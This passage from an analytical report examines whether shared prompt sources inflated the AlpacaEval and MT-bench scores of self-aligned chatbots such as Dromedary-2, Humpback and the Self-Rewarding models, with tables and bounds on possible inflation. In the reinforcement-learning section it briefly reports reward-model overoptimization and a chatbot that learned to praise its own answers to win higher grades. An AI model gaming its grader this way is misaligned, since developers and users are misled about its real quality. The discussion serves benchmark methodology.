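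The first step connects Dromedary-2 to another part of AlpacaEval, the 129 questions from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Those questions are in the test split of Anthropic's dataset. Sun and colleagues used that split to measure the reward model's accuracy, so they presumably kept it out of training. But they trained the reward model on many other conversations with the same crowdworkers.

The Self-Rewarding models grade their own replies, and the data used to train them to do this also came from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers ranked several replies to the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write a justification and a score for each reply. They kept the results only where the scores agreed with the volunteers' ranking, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for measuring how well the model grades. They state that these examples do not overlap with the 3,200 pairs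 used for fine-tuning.

The Temporal Self-Rewarding models learned to grade from UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues took the 2,000 examples whose answers varied most in quality, had GPT-4o score the answers, and kept the 1,871 examples where its scores ranked them in their original order.

### Prompts for tuning and stopping

Developers also need prompts for comparing versions of a model before the final test. If some of these prompts are test questions, developers may pick the version that happens to do best on the test, even if no test question was in the training data.

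Li and colleagues took a precaution against this when evaluating Humpback. They gathered prompts from seven sources. The first five are AlpacaEval's, with the same counts, and total 805 prompts. The other two are 300 prompts from LIMA, a chatbot trained on a small hand-picked dataset, and 64 that the researchers supplied themselves. They then drew a development set of 256 prompts that excluded everything in AlpacaEval, so all 256 must come from the 364 prompts in the last two sources.

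Yuan and colleagues followed the same approach for the Self-Rewarding models, but it is less clear that they excluded AlpacaEval prompts. They used 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop training and 256 test prompts to compare versions directly, and they describe both sets as coming from various sources, following Li and colleagues. If both sets came from the seven Humpback sources, which contain only 364 prompts outside AlpacaEval, and had no prompts in common, at least 145 of the 509 would also be AlpacaEval questions. Yuan and colleagues may have found prompts elsewhere, or the two sets may overlap, so this does not prove that they used test questions to decide when to stop training. Even if they did, the effect was probably small, because Claude 2 judged the validation answers while GPT-4 judged the test, and the validation results only determined which of several saved versions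 to keep.

### The recipes set against AlpacaEval

The matrix below compares each training stage with the five sources of AlpacaEval. "Same source" means that the prompts come from the same collection or the same writers. "Via seeds" means that a model wrote the prompts after learning from that source. "Related population" means that similar people wrote the prompts, with no documented common origin. "Unclear" marks the stages that use UltraFeedback, whose prompts Wang and colleagues do not trace.

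| Model and stage | Self-Instruct (252) | OpenAssistant (188) | Koala (156) | Anthropic (129) | Vicuna (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary, fine-tuning | same source, via seeds | none known | none known | none known | none known |
| Dromedary-2, fine-tuning | none known | same source | related population | none known | none known |
| Dromedary-2, reward model | none known | same source | none known | same source | none known |
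| Dromedary-2, reinforcement learning | none known | same source | related population | none known | none known |
| Humpback, seed data | none known | same source | none known | none known | none known |
| Humpback, web-based pairs | none known | same source, via seeds | none known | none known | none known |
| Self-Rewarding, fine-tuning and grading | none known | same source | none known | none known | none known |
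| Self-Rewarding, preference rounds | none known | same source, via seeds | none known | none known | none known |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, fine-tuning | unclear | same source | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, grading | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, preference rounds | unclear | same source | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Dromedary-2 has the broadest connection to AlpacaEval. OpenAssistant and Anthropic together account for 317 of the 805 prompts, or 39.4%. The chatbot itself was trained on requests from the same volunteers as the 188 OpenAssistant prompts, but only its reward model was trained on data from the same crowdworkers as the 129 Anthropic prompts. Adding Koala's 156 prompts, whose link to ShareGPT is only an inference, would bring the total to 473, or 58.8%.

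The connected share is 23.4% for Humpback and the Self-Rewarding models, all of it from OpenAssistant. It is at least 23.4% for the Temporal Self-Rewarding models.

These percentages describe the test. They don't measure how many of its questions a model was trained on or how much that raised its score. A model could share a source with 39.4% of the questions and score no higher as a result.

The developers' choice of test also matters. Dromedary's training shares a source with 31.3% of AlpacaEval, but Sun and colleagues compared it with other chatbots on the 80 Vicuna questions, which have no known link to its training. The Dromedary result is therefore less open to this objection than the AlpacaEval results of the four later recipes. MT-bench scores are also less open to it, because none of the five recipes uses prompts from the researchers who wrote the MT-bench questions.

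### What the counts leave out

Readers who know these models mainly from leaderboard tables could easily miss this, because the tables describe training data by how much human labelling it required. In their AlpacaEval comparison, Sun and colleagues list 6 "Labeled Examples" for Dromedary-2 and 9,000 for Guanaco, a chatbot that other researchers trained on selected OpenAssistant conversations. The column leaves out prompts without answers, so Dromedary-2 appears to have needed over a thousand times less human data, although it trained on about as many OpenAssistant prompts as Guanaco and on 140,000 others.

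Sun and colleagues counted differently for the first Dromedary, whose total of fewer than 300 lines includes the seed prompts. Counting the human-written prompts from ShareGPT, Dolly and OpenAssistant the same way would bring Dromedary-2's total to at least 110,000. The change is defensible, since the project was trying to save people the work of writing answers, but a reader comparing "fewer than 300 lines" with "6" would conclude that the second model used less human input than the first, when it used several hundred times more human-written prompts.

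Humpback's figure of "3k" annotated examples is more complete because it includes the prompts. Each of the 3,200 seeds is a prompt with its answer. The other 42,000 prompts appear only in a separate column for total examples, which is fair, since a model wrote them. The figure doesn't show where the seeds came from, but Li and colleagues give the source in the text and point out that Guanaco and OpenAssistant's own chatbots trained on it too.

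Yuan and colleagues use a third convention. Their leaderboard table marks models that learned from "alignment targets" that were proprietary or copied from a stronger model. It marks Llama 2-Chat for proprietary data but leaves the Self-Rewarding models unmarked, even though Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts for their preference rounds. This is consistent, because a target is an answer and the Self-Rewarding models wrote their own answers. Llama 2-Chat may not have been needed to write the prompts. In a small trial, Yuan and colleagues had three versions of their own model write new prompts from 30 sets of examples, and every version succeeded each time.

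All three counting conventions are useful for measuring cost, but none shows which collections the prompts came from. A reader needs that information to judge a possible advantage on AlpacaEval.

### What the developers report about overlap

When describing their data and tests, the developers of these five recipes don't mention searching the training prompts for questions from AlpacaEval, Vicuna-bench or MT-bench. This isn't evidence that test questions leaked into training, since the developers may have searched and found nothing worth reporting. Sun and colleagues also released the code for both Dromedary models, which could include a filter that their papers leave out.

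The Vicuna questions are unlikely to have leaked into the first Dromedary's training prompts. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, about a month before LMSYS published the questions, so LLaMA could have reproduced one only by coincidence.

Humpback and the Self-Rewarding models each used 3,200 seeds from the OpenAssistant dataset, but their developers don't specify which file the seeds came from. If they came from the training file, and AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions came from the validation file, as seems likely, then none of the 188 is among the seeds, apart from possible rewordings. If the seeds came from an undivided file, they would include about 130 of the 188, because they make up about 70% of OpenAssistant's roughly 4,500 English opening prompts in complete conversation trees. The models would then have been trained on one AlpacaEval question in six, each paired with a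 volunteer's best answer.

There is some evidence that Sun and colleagues used the training file for Dromedary-2. They describe the 9,800 prompts for the reward model as the first prompt of each conversation tree, but OpenAssistant has 10,968 complete trees. Some trees were therefore set aside, as expected if the prompts came from the training file. The evidence is weaker for the 10,000 OpenAssistant prompts used in fine-tuning, which may be the same set, rounded up.

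The lack of a reported search is more noticeable because the same researchers looked for repeats elsewhere. Li and colleagues list seven test sources totaling 1,169 prompts but count 1,130 unique ones, so they apparently compared the sources with one another and found 39 duplicates. Yuan and colleagues discarded any generated prompt that was too similar to an existing one, using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They could easily have run the same comparison against AlpacaEval's 805 questions. The Koala team had already removed test queries that resembled its training data in April 2023, before any of these papers appeared.

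A search of that kind would find only instance-level overlap. Yuan and colleagues come closest to raising the issue of same-source overlap. Their models improved less in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in other parts of MT-bench, and they suggest that this is because OpenAssistant's prompts contain few such tasks. If a prompt source can limit a model's gains on tests that differ from it, it can presumably also increase gains on tests that resemble it, but Yuan and colleagues do not discuss this. They sorted all 805 AlpacaEval questions by topic, complexity and expected answer length, and reported how the win rate changed in each group, but they did not sort the questions by source.

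## How a shared source can raise a reported gain

A shared source raises a score only if training makes the model's answers to the test questions better, or at least more appealing to the judge. This can happen in four main ways. The model may repeat an answer it has learned, or pick up habits that suit one kind of request. Its developers may train it against a grader that works best on such requests, or keep the version of the model that handles them best. Only repeating an answer requires the test question, or a close rewording, to be in the training data. Self-alignment weakens this effect the most, because a model improves little by memorizing answers it wrote itself, but the other three can still raise the score.

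### Repeating a learned answer

If the fine-tuning data contains a test question with an answer, training makes that answer more probable, and the model may reproduce it nearly word for word in the test. In that case the judge is grading the work of whoever wrote it, so the gain depends on how much better that writer is than the model.

Dromedary-2 generated its own fine-tuning answers, so memorizing one would only teach it to repeat something it could already produce. A small gain is still possible, because principles and worked examples guided those answers. But the model was trained on 150,000 prompts, so a few test questions among them would make little difference. Reinforcement learning could in principle let a model find the best-graded answer to a particular question by trial and error, but the best versions of Dromedary-2 had generated less than one reply per prompt on average at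 that stage, so they had little opportunity to do this.

Humpback and the Self-Rewarding models had more to memorize, since their OpenAssistant seed data included the answers that volunteers ranked highest. But those answers may not win AlpacaEval comparisons. OpenAssistant's supervised chatbot was trained to imitate the volunteers' answers, and Li and colleagues list its AlpacaEval win rate as 54.97%, against 87.94% for the best Humpback model. Repeating the volunteers' answers would lower Humpback's score if they are not much better than the chatbot's imitations.

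People also repeat each other, so a shared source produces some instance-level overlap by chance. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Chatbot Arena rankings, 7.3% of a sample of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Counting near-identical prompts raises the figure to 9%. Arena visitors probably repeat themselves more than OpenAssistant's volunteers did, since many visitors try the same riddles on every new model. Even at 7.3%, only about 14 of AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions would have a match in the training data. A model that went from winning half of those 14 to winning all of them would gain seven wins, or 0.9 points overall.

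### Learning what suits one kind of request

Practicing on similar questions can also help a model do better on questions it has never seen. It may have learned more about the topics a group of users asks about, how long an answer they expect, or when to use a list.

A shared source can raise a reported gain even when a model writes its own training answers, because the prompts still determine which kinds of requests it is trained on. Answering 100,000 ShareGPT and OpenAssistant prompts trained Dromedary-2 to use the overview-to-summary style of its worked examples on casual, open-ended requests, which make up much of AlpacaEval. It would have had less of this training if all its prompts had been short classification tasks.

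Li and colleagues rely on a similar effect. They describe their OpenAssistant seeds as having "the same distribution as the target domain", meaning an AI assistant's replies. Fine-tuning on their web-based examples alone did not beat fine-tuning on the seeds alone, but combining the two did much better than either. This is consistent with the seeds suiting the test, but a volunteer's reply may also simply be a better example than a passage from a web page.

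In a more directly relevant experiment, Li and colleagues added an instruction to every training example. Seed examples had an instruction to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the others had one to answer with knowledge from web search. If training on the seeds had given the model a style that the judge especially liked, using the seeds' instruction at test time should have raised the win rate. The win rate was 62.69% with that instruction and 62.70% with none. Using both instructions gave 66.47%, but the standard errors were about three points. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of style, because the test questions alone may have been enough to bring out the seeds' style.

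### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, the risk comes from the grader, which is itself a model fitted to particular data. When Dubois and colleagues pushed their models to earn higher and higher grades from a reward model, the win rate rose for a while, then fell as the grades kept rising. They attribute the fall to the reward model's imperfect estimate of what people prefer.

A reward model is presumably most accurate on prompts like those it learned from. If so, a chatbot trained with a reward model that learned from OpenAssistant prompts could keep improving on similar requests after it had stopped improving on others. A test with many OpenAssistant questions would then overstate the gain users could expect on other requests. The concern applies to Dromedary-2, whose reward model finished its training on OpenAssistant prompts, although the effect on the chatbot's score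 is unknown.

Developers also correct the reward model after seeing what goes wrong on their own prompts. Sun and colleagues noticed that their chatbot had begun to praise its own answers, which made the reward model less accurate. When they added a self-praising sentence to a standard set of test replies, the reward model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.3%. Adding a principle against such comments raised it to 89.8%. They wrote similar principles against vague advice and against needless extra examples in mathematics. These corrections work well for the faults developers see, which are those that appear on requests like the ones in the training pool.

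### Choosing between versions of a model

When developers keep the version of a model that scores best on a development set, they select partly for luck. On 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the highest-scoring of five equally good versions could look as much as 3.6 points better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069 on Chatbot Arena, with four other models between them. A developer who published only the higher rating would gain 17 points without improving the model.

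A real difference between versions carries over from a development set to a test with different questions, while luck does not. If one version is three points better on OpenAssistant-style requests and three points worse on everything else, it will have an advantage on both a development set drawn from OpenAssistant and the OpenAssistant part of AlpacaEval, even if the two sets share no questions. Removing test questions from the development set, as Li and colleagues did, keeps luck from carrying over but does not necessarily remove the effect of a shared source. Their remaining prompts came from sources outside AlpacaEval, which largely avoids both problems.

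As *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out, developers may also use test-like prompts before training starts to decide how much weight to give each data source, without training on the prompts themselves.

### What a shared source can add to a win rate

AlpacaEval's win rate is an average over 805 questions. It is therefore also an average of the win rates on the five sources, weighted by their shares of the test:

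$$W = \sum_k s_k w_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{n_k}{805}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions from source $k$, and $w_k$ is the model's win rate on them. If sharing a source with the test raises $w_k$ by $d_k$ points, the overall score rises by

$$I = \sum_k s_k d_k$$

OpenAssistant supplies 188 of the 805 questions (23.4%), so a 10-point rise in the win rate on those questions raises the overall win rate by 2.3 points. If the win rate on the Anthropic questions also rose by 10 points, the overall gain would be 3.9 points.

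A paper on a training method usually reports a gain over some other model, and the other model's score may be inflated too. If $A$ is the comparison model and $B$ the new one, then

$$W_B - W_A = \text{true gain} + (I_B - I_A)$$

A shared source distorts a reported gain only if it inflates one model's score more than the other's. If OpenAssistant inflates both scores by 3 points, the reported gain is correct. If it inflates the older model's score more, the paper understates the improvement. In Yuan and colleagues' comparisons between successive Self-Rewarding models, some of the inflation cancels because every version started from the same OpenAssistant seeds. It doesn't cancel completely, because the later versions also trained on more prompts in the OpenAssistant style.

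The inflation cancels only if the lifts are equal, and using the same number of prompts does not guarantee that. A model that already wins 95% of the OpenAssistant questions can gain at most five percentage points on them, however many similar prompts it trains on.

This ceiling also limits how inflated a high score can be. Suppose a model would win the same share $u$ of the questions from every source if it had no connection to any of them, and suppose its training lets it win all the questions from the connected sources, whose combined share is $s$. Then $W = s + (1-s)u$, and the inflation is

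$$W - u = \frac{s(1-W)}{1-s}$$

Dromedary-2's win rate was 88.32%. This could be at most 3.6 points too high if only the OpenAssistant questions helped it, or 7.6 points if the Anthropic questions did too. Including the Koala questions, whose connection is less certain, would raise the limit to 16.6 points. These limits are rough because some sources are harder than others.

### What the AlpacaEval scores allow

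The models below are long out of date, but their scores show how much a shared source could have affected the claims their developers made in 2023. GPT-4 judged the responses in both tests. The scores come from Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), an early table of MT-bench results.

| Model | Starting model | Used OpenAssistant prompts | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-bench |
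|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Llama 2 | not known | 92.66 | 6.88 |
| Dromedary-2 70B | Llama 2 | yes | 88.32 | 7.37 |
| Humpback 70B | Llama 2 | yes | 87.94 | – |
| Humpback 65B | LLaMA | yes | 83.71 | – |
| Guanaco 65B | LLaMA | yes | 71.80 | 6.41 |
| LIMA 65B | LLaMA | none known | 62.70 | – |

Guanaco 65B and LIMA 65B started from the same model, and only Guanaco is known to have used OpenAssistant. Guanaco leads by 9.1 points, or about 73 questions. If the OpenAssistant questions alone explained that lead, training on OpenAssistant would have had to raise Guanaco's win rate on them by 39 points. But if LIMA won 62.7% of those questions, as it did of the whole test, Guanaco could have led by at most 37.3 points on them. A lift of 10 points is more plausible. It would account for 2.3 points of the overall lead, which is roughly the standard error of the difference between the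 two scores.

Humpback 65B scores 21 points higher than LIMA. For the shared source alone to explain that gap, it would have to raise Humpback's score on the OpenAssistant questions by 90 points, which is far too much to be plausible.

Both calculations assume that training on OpenAssistant prompts helps only on OpenAssistant questions, and the bound fails if it helps on the other sources too. For example, Guanaco may have learned from the volunteers to write fuller answers, which may have raised its win rate by nine points on every source. That would explain the entire lead without a large increase on any source. The gain would not be inflation if the fuller answers were more helpful to all kinds of users. If GPT-4 rated them higher without their being more helpful, the score would be misleading because of the judge, not the shared source.

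Dromedary-2 and Humpback 70B differ by only 0.38 points, or three questions. Both used OpenAssistant, so some inflation should cancel out, but Humpback relied on it more heavily. The comparison therefore can't measure the inflation, and the small gap doesn't show that either score is accurate.

Li and colleagues list four chatbots with 33 billion parameters that all trained on OpenAssistant data. OpenAssistant's supervised chatbot scored 54.97%, Guanaco 65.96%, OpenAssistant's reinforcement-learning version 66.52% and Humpback 79.84%. The scores span about 25 points, and Humpback did best with the fewest human-written examples. Training on this data therefore does not guarantee a high score, and something else must account for most of the differences among these four.

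### Comparing AlpacaEval with MT-bench

If training on OpenAssistant raised a model's AlpacaEval score, the model should compare less well with others on MT-bench, which has no known link to OpenAssistant. Vicuna-13B, which was trained on ShareGPT, is a convenient comparison because its MT-bench score is close to those of several models trained on OpenAssistant. Its AlpacaEval score comes from AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, and the MT-bench scores come from LMSYS.

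| Model | Training prompts | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | ShareGPT | 6.39 | 70.4 |
| OpenAssistant, supervised | OpenAssistant | 6.41 | 55.0 |
| Guanaco 65B | OpenAssistant | 6.41 | 71.8 |
| Guanaco 33B | OpenAssistant | 6.53 | 66.0 |

OpenAssistant prompts don't appear to give a large advantage on AlpacaEval. Of the three models that used them, Guanaco 65B is 1.4 points ahead of Vicuna, which is within the standard error, and the other two are behind. Guanaco 33B trails Vicuna-13B by more than four points on AlpacaEval, but the two are rated almost equal on Chatbot Arena, at 1065 and 1061, where visitors ask their own questions.

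This is evidence against a large advantage, but other factors could hide a smaller one. The ChatGPT replies in ShareGPT are much longer than OpenAssistant's, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to prefer long answers. Vicuna may also have gained something from the Koala questions, and the two tables may cover different releases of Vicuna.

Dromedary-2 fits the same pattern. It has the broadest known connection to AlpacaEval of any self-aligned model. Its developers wanted to show that it could beat Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, and it did on MT-bench, by 7.37 to 6.88. But it lost by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval, where a shared source should have helped it.

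Dromedary-2's AlpacaEval score may be inflated even though it lost to LLaMA-2-Chat. It may have gained a few points from OpenAssistant, in which case the true gap is larger. LLaMA-2-Chat is not a clean comparison either, because Meta trained its reward models partly on Anthropic's harmlessness data and other open datasets. But the claim that Dromedary-2 was the better chatbot is based on MT-bench, and a shared source on AlpacaEval cannot have produced that result.

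Dromedary-2's lead on MT-bench is 0.73 on first turns but only 0.23 on second turns. The training prompts may have contributed to this difference, because Sun and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, and practice on single requests may have helped the model with opening questions. However, reinforcement learning on the same single requests raised its second-turn score by 0.62 and its first-turn score by only 0.29, so practice on the format cannot fully explain the larger first-turn lead.

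Sun and colleagues also applied their reinforcement-learning method to LLaMA-2-Chat for 100 steps. Its MT-bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.95, whereas the same stage raised Dromedary-2's from 6.91 to 7.37. If contact with the prompts were enough to raise a score, LLaMA-2-Chat should have gained more. But LLaMA-2-Chat had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and may have had less left to learn, and Sun and colleagues used a different set of principles for it. They do not report its AlpacaEval score after the extra training, which would have been more informative here.

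Dromedary-2 also led LLaMA-2-Chat on BBH (reasoning), HumanEval (programming), and TydiQA (multilingual question answering), none of which uses an LLM judge to check answers. Both chatbots started from the Llama 2 base model, whose scores help explain the lead.

| Test | Llama 2 70B base | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Dromedary-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, direct answers | 53.1 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 35.0 | 40.6 |
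| TydiQA | 63.5 | 27.9 | 64.3 |

Dromedary-2 leads LLaMA-2-Chat on BBH and TydiQA mainly because Meta's training lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's scores. Dromedary-2 finished within two points of the base model on both, and it improved substantially only on HumanEval, by nine points. These results show that its training did little damage and helped with programming, but they are little evidence of how helpful it is in conversation. The prompts also had some influence on the results, since more than a quarter of Dromedary-2's fine-tuning prompts came from OpenOrca, whose academic tasks are closer to BBH and TydiQA than ordinary chat requests are.

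### Other explanations for the same scores

Changing the starting model can affect a win rate as much as a large lift from a shared source. Humpback's win rate rose by 4.2 points when Li and colleagues moved from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Training on OpenAssistant would have to raise the win rate on questions from OpenAssistant by 18 points to have the same effect on the overall win rate. Dromedary-2 leads Guanaco 65B by 16.5 points, but Dromedary-2 started from Llama 2 and Guanaco from LLaMA, so not all of the lead can be credited to self-alignment.

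Answer length has an even larger effect. When AlpacaEval's maintainers told the reference model in version 2.0 to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%, with no training and the same questions. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%. A gain confined to the OpenAssistant questions would have to be 60 points on those questions to raise the overall win rate by 14 points.

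Sun and colleagues rewarded longer replies to general questions and penalized longer replies to reasoning questions. The bonus for general questions was five times the reply's length in tokens divided by 1,024, so 400 extra tokens added about 1.95 points. If they added this to the reward model's unscaled grades, it was a strong incentive, because a gap of 1.95 on that scale means that the reward model assigns about an 88% probability to the higher-graded reply being better. They justified the bonus with evidence from the AlpacaEval and MT-bench papers that people and well-trained chatbots prefer longer replies. A reward based on what judges prefer can raise scores on any test that uses such a judge, wherever the test's questions come from.

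*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on only the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat a LIMA-trained model on 46.3% of prompts and lost on 28.3%. Against a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, it won on 72.4% and lost on 15.2%. Both models in the second comparison drew their prompts from the Alpaca pool, so a difference in source cannot explain that result. Length is the obvious candidate, though the longest examples may also have been better in other ways.

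The judge may also favor answers that resemble its own. Li and colleagues measured how quickly the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rises with the amount of training data, fitting the formula $w = \alpha \log N + C$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The slope $\alpha$ was 1.99 for Alpaca, 4.43 for OpenAssistant, which shares a source with the test, and 5.40 for Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's prompts with answers from GPT-4. New answers to the same prompts more than doubled the slope, but because GPT-4 was also the judge, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better answers and how much from the judge's bias. The maintainers of AlpacaEval consider this bias less serious than the bias toward longer answers, and in their small comparison, three judges ranked the models in the same order. The bias should matter less for Dromedary-2 and Humpback, which did not learn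 from GPT-4's answers.

Human raters can help rule out a model judge's preferences as the explanation for a gain, but a shared source can still affect the results if the raters see the same questions. Li and colleagues had people compare Humpback's answers with those of other chatbots on their larger test, which has more prompts from LIMA than from OpenAssistant. The known connections therefore favored LIMA over Humpback, but people still preferred Humpback, and their judgments across the chatbots roughly matched GPT-4's.

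## Experiments that change the training prompts

Finished chatbots differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much a shared prompt source contributes. Training the same model several times on different data and comparing the test scores is more informative. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2023. Most changed the answers in the training data along with the prompts, but in two the model wrote its own answers, as in self-alignment.

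### Adding Chatbot Arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reports the largest effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, using no data from Chatbot Arena, a mix with 30% Arena data and a mix with 70%. The rest of each mix came from a private collection of general instruction, mathematics, coding and multilingual examples. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which built the base model and has chatbots competing on Chatbot Arena.

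They tested the three versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Chatbot Arena's operators selected from visitors' submissions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For contrast, they also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
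| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The Arena-Hard win rate rose by 26.4 points, or 132 more wins. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about three points, so chance cannot explain the increase. Singh and colleagues report in their conference slides that the models trained on Arena data also did better in direct comparisons with the version trained without it, so the gain does not depend on using Llama as the opponent.

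The first 30% of Arena data added 19.2 points and the next 40% added only 7.2, so a pool may not need to be dominated by one source to have an effect. However, the experiment had no version with 5% or 10% of Arena data, which would be closer to the 6.7% of Dromedary-2's fine-tuning prompts that came from OpenAssistant.

### What else the Arena data changed

The 26 points can't be attributed to the prompts alone. A model that trains on Arena battles presumably also learns from the chatbots' answers, some of which came from commercial chatbots much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. The versions with more Arena data may have had better answers to imitate. A self-aligned model that takes only the prompts from a pool would not get this benefit.

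Some of the Arena-Hard questions may also have been in the training data, because Arena visitors often repeat their own and one another's prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that visitors sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Repeats from one month to the next are less common, at 9%, the figure mentioned earlier that includes both exact and near-identical prompts.

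Given those rates, repeats probably explain part of the gain but not most of it. If 9% of the Arena-Hard questions had a match in the training mix, and training raised the model's win rate on them from 23.5% to 100%, its overall win rate would rise by 6.9 points. For repeats to explain all 26.4 points this way, about 35% of the questions would need a match. A mix that covers many months could contain more matches than a single month does, but Arena-Hard's operators selected for complex problems, which should have excluded many of the riddles that visitors like to repeat. Singh and colleagues call Arena-Hard a held-out set, but their account of the experiment does not mention searching the training mix for its questions.

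They concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is too different from a chat test to support this conclusion. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter chatbot on 14 different preference datasets. Its MMLU score stayed between 54.7% and 55.7%, while its average on tests of instruction following, which include AlpacaEval, ranged from 43.4 to 52.8. Training that improved a chatbot's answers to every kind of request could therefore leave its MMLU score unchanged. A chat test with questions from another source would have been a better control.

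Two of the 14 sets came from Chatbot Arena, so the same study offers something close to that control. Arena preferences from 2023 raised the average on instruction-following tests from 44.2 to 50.8, and a set from 2024 raised it to 50.7, although these tests do not take their questions from the Arena. Arena data therefore seems to help with chat in general, and at least part of the 26-point gain on Arena-Hard would probably carry over to other chat tests. However, the chatbot's average on two safety tests fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 set and to 58.1 with the 2024 set.

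### The Arena operators' reply

Singh and colleagues described the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, rejected the experiment as evidence about its leaderboard. It pointed out that the figure comes from a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge and no human votes, and called it "not representative of Chatbot Arena".

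The objection is fair for the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues justified using Arena-Hard by its 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation across many models shows only that the two tests usually rank models in a similar order, not that training on Arena data would raise a model's standing equally on both. The objection is weak for AlpacaEval and MT-bench because, like Arena-Hard, they are fixed lists of questions with an LLM judge.

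Researchers also disagree about whether such a gain is a fault. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is clearly wrong, from training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model. If the aim is to satisfy people, data about their preferences is the right training material. On this view, a comparison is unfair only when some developers can train on the task much more than others, which fits the earlier point that equal inflation of scores does not affect a comparison.

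How legitimate the gain is also depends on who the chatbot is for. Arena visitors lean towards software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena prompts that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so samples taken a year or two apart can differ considerably. OpenAssistant's training and validation prompts are more alike, since volunteers wrote both during a single project that published its data in April 2023.

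### Eight training sets and two tests

An older experiment, in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), compared more sources by training LLaMA separately on eight public datasets. It used the paper's new method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory. The OpenAssistant version became Guanaco, one of the chatbots in the AlpacaEval comparisons above. The researchers tested the models on MMLU and on Vicuna-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The results below are for the 13-billion-parameter models.

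| Training set | How people made it | MMLU (%) | Vicuna-bench (% of ChatGPT's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers wrote it | 46.4 | 90.4 |
| Alpaca | Generated with a model | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers chatted with a model | 44.6 | 62.5 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Generated with a model | 48.1 | 60.5 |
| Chip2 | Mixed methods | 41.6 | 59.5 |
| Longform | Mixed methods | 43.2 | 53.6 |
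| Self-Instruct | Generated with a model | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| FLAN v2 | Collected academic tasks | 51.4 | 47.0 |

FLAN v2 gave the best result on MMLU and the worst on Vicuna-bench. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a model's score probably depends on how similar its training data is to the test. For example, they describe FLAN v2 as similar to MMLU and Chip2 as similar to chat.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on FLAN v2. Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.14, as one would expect if different data helped on each test. Without FLAN v2 it is 0.71, so the other seven datasets rank fairly similarly on both tests. Chip2 weakly shows the opposite pattern, ranking seventh on MMLU and fifth on Vicuna-bench. Unlike the other datasets, FLAN v2 also has many answers that are only a word or a short phrase. A model that learned to answer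 so briefly would do badly on Vicuna-bench even if its training prompts had been ordinary chat requests.

Because Guanaco did so well, Dettmers and colleagues checked whether its training data contained any of the Vicuna questions. They used fuzzy string matching, which finds similar but not identical texts, and read the closest matches themselves. They found no overlapping prompts. The two sets also come from different sources, since GPT-4 wrote the Vicuna questions.

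So neither kind of overlap can explain why the OpenAssistant model beat the Alpaca model by 21 points on Vicuna-bench. Training on OpenAssistant's conversations evidently produces a chatbot that a GPT-4 judge rates highly. Such a model should do well on AlpacaEval too, even if AlpacaEval contained no OpenAssistant questions.

The table also provides little evidence that training on model-generated prompts gives an advantage on Vicuna-bench. Models trained on the three datasets generated with a model scored between 49% and 69%, well below the result for OpenAssistant. However, the datasets also differ in answer quality, so a small advantage could still exist.

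### Testing Guanaco on OpenAssistant's own questions

Dettmers and colleagues also built a test that shares a source with Guanaco's training data. They took every user message from OpenAssistant's validation file, along with the earlier turns of its conversation, which gave 953 prompts in several languages. If AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions come from the same file, as seems likely, this test includes them.

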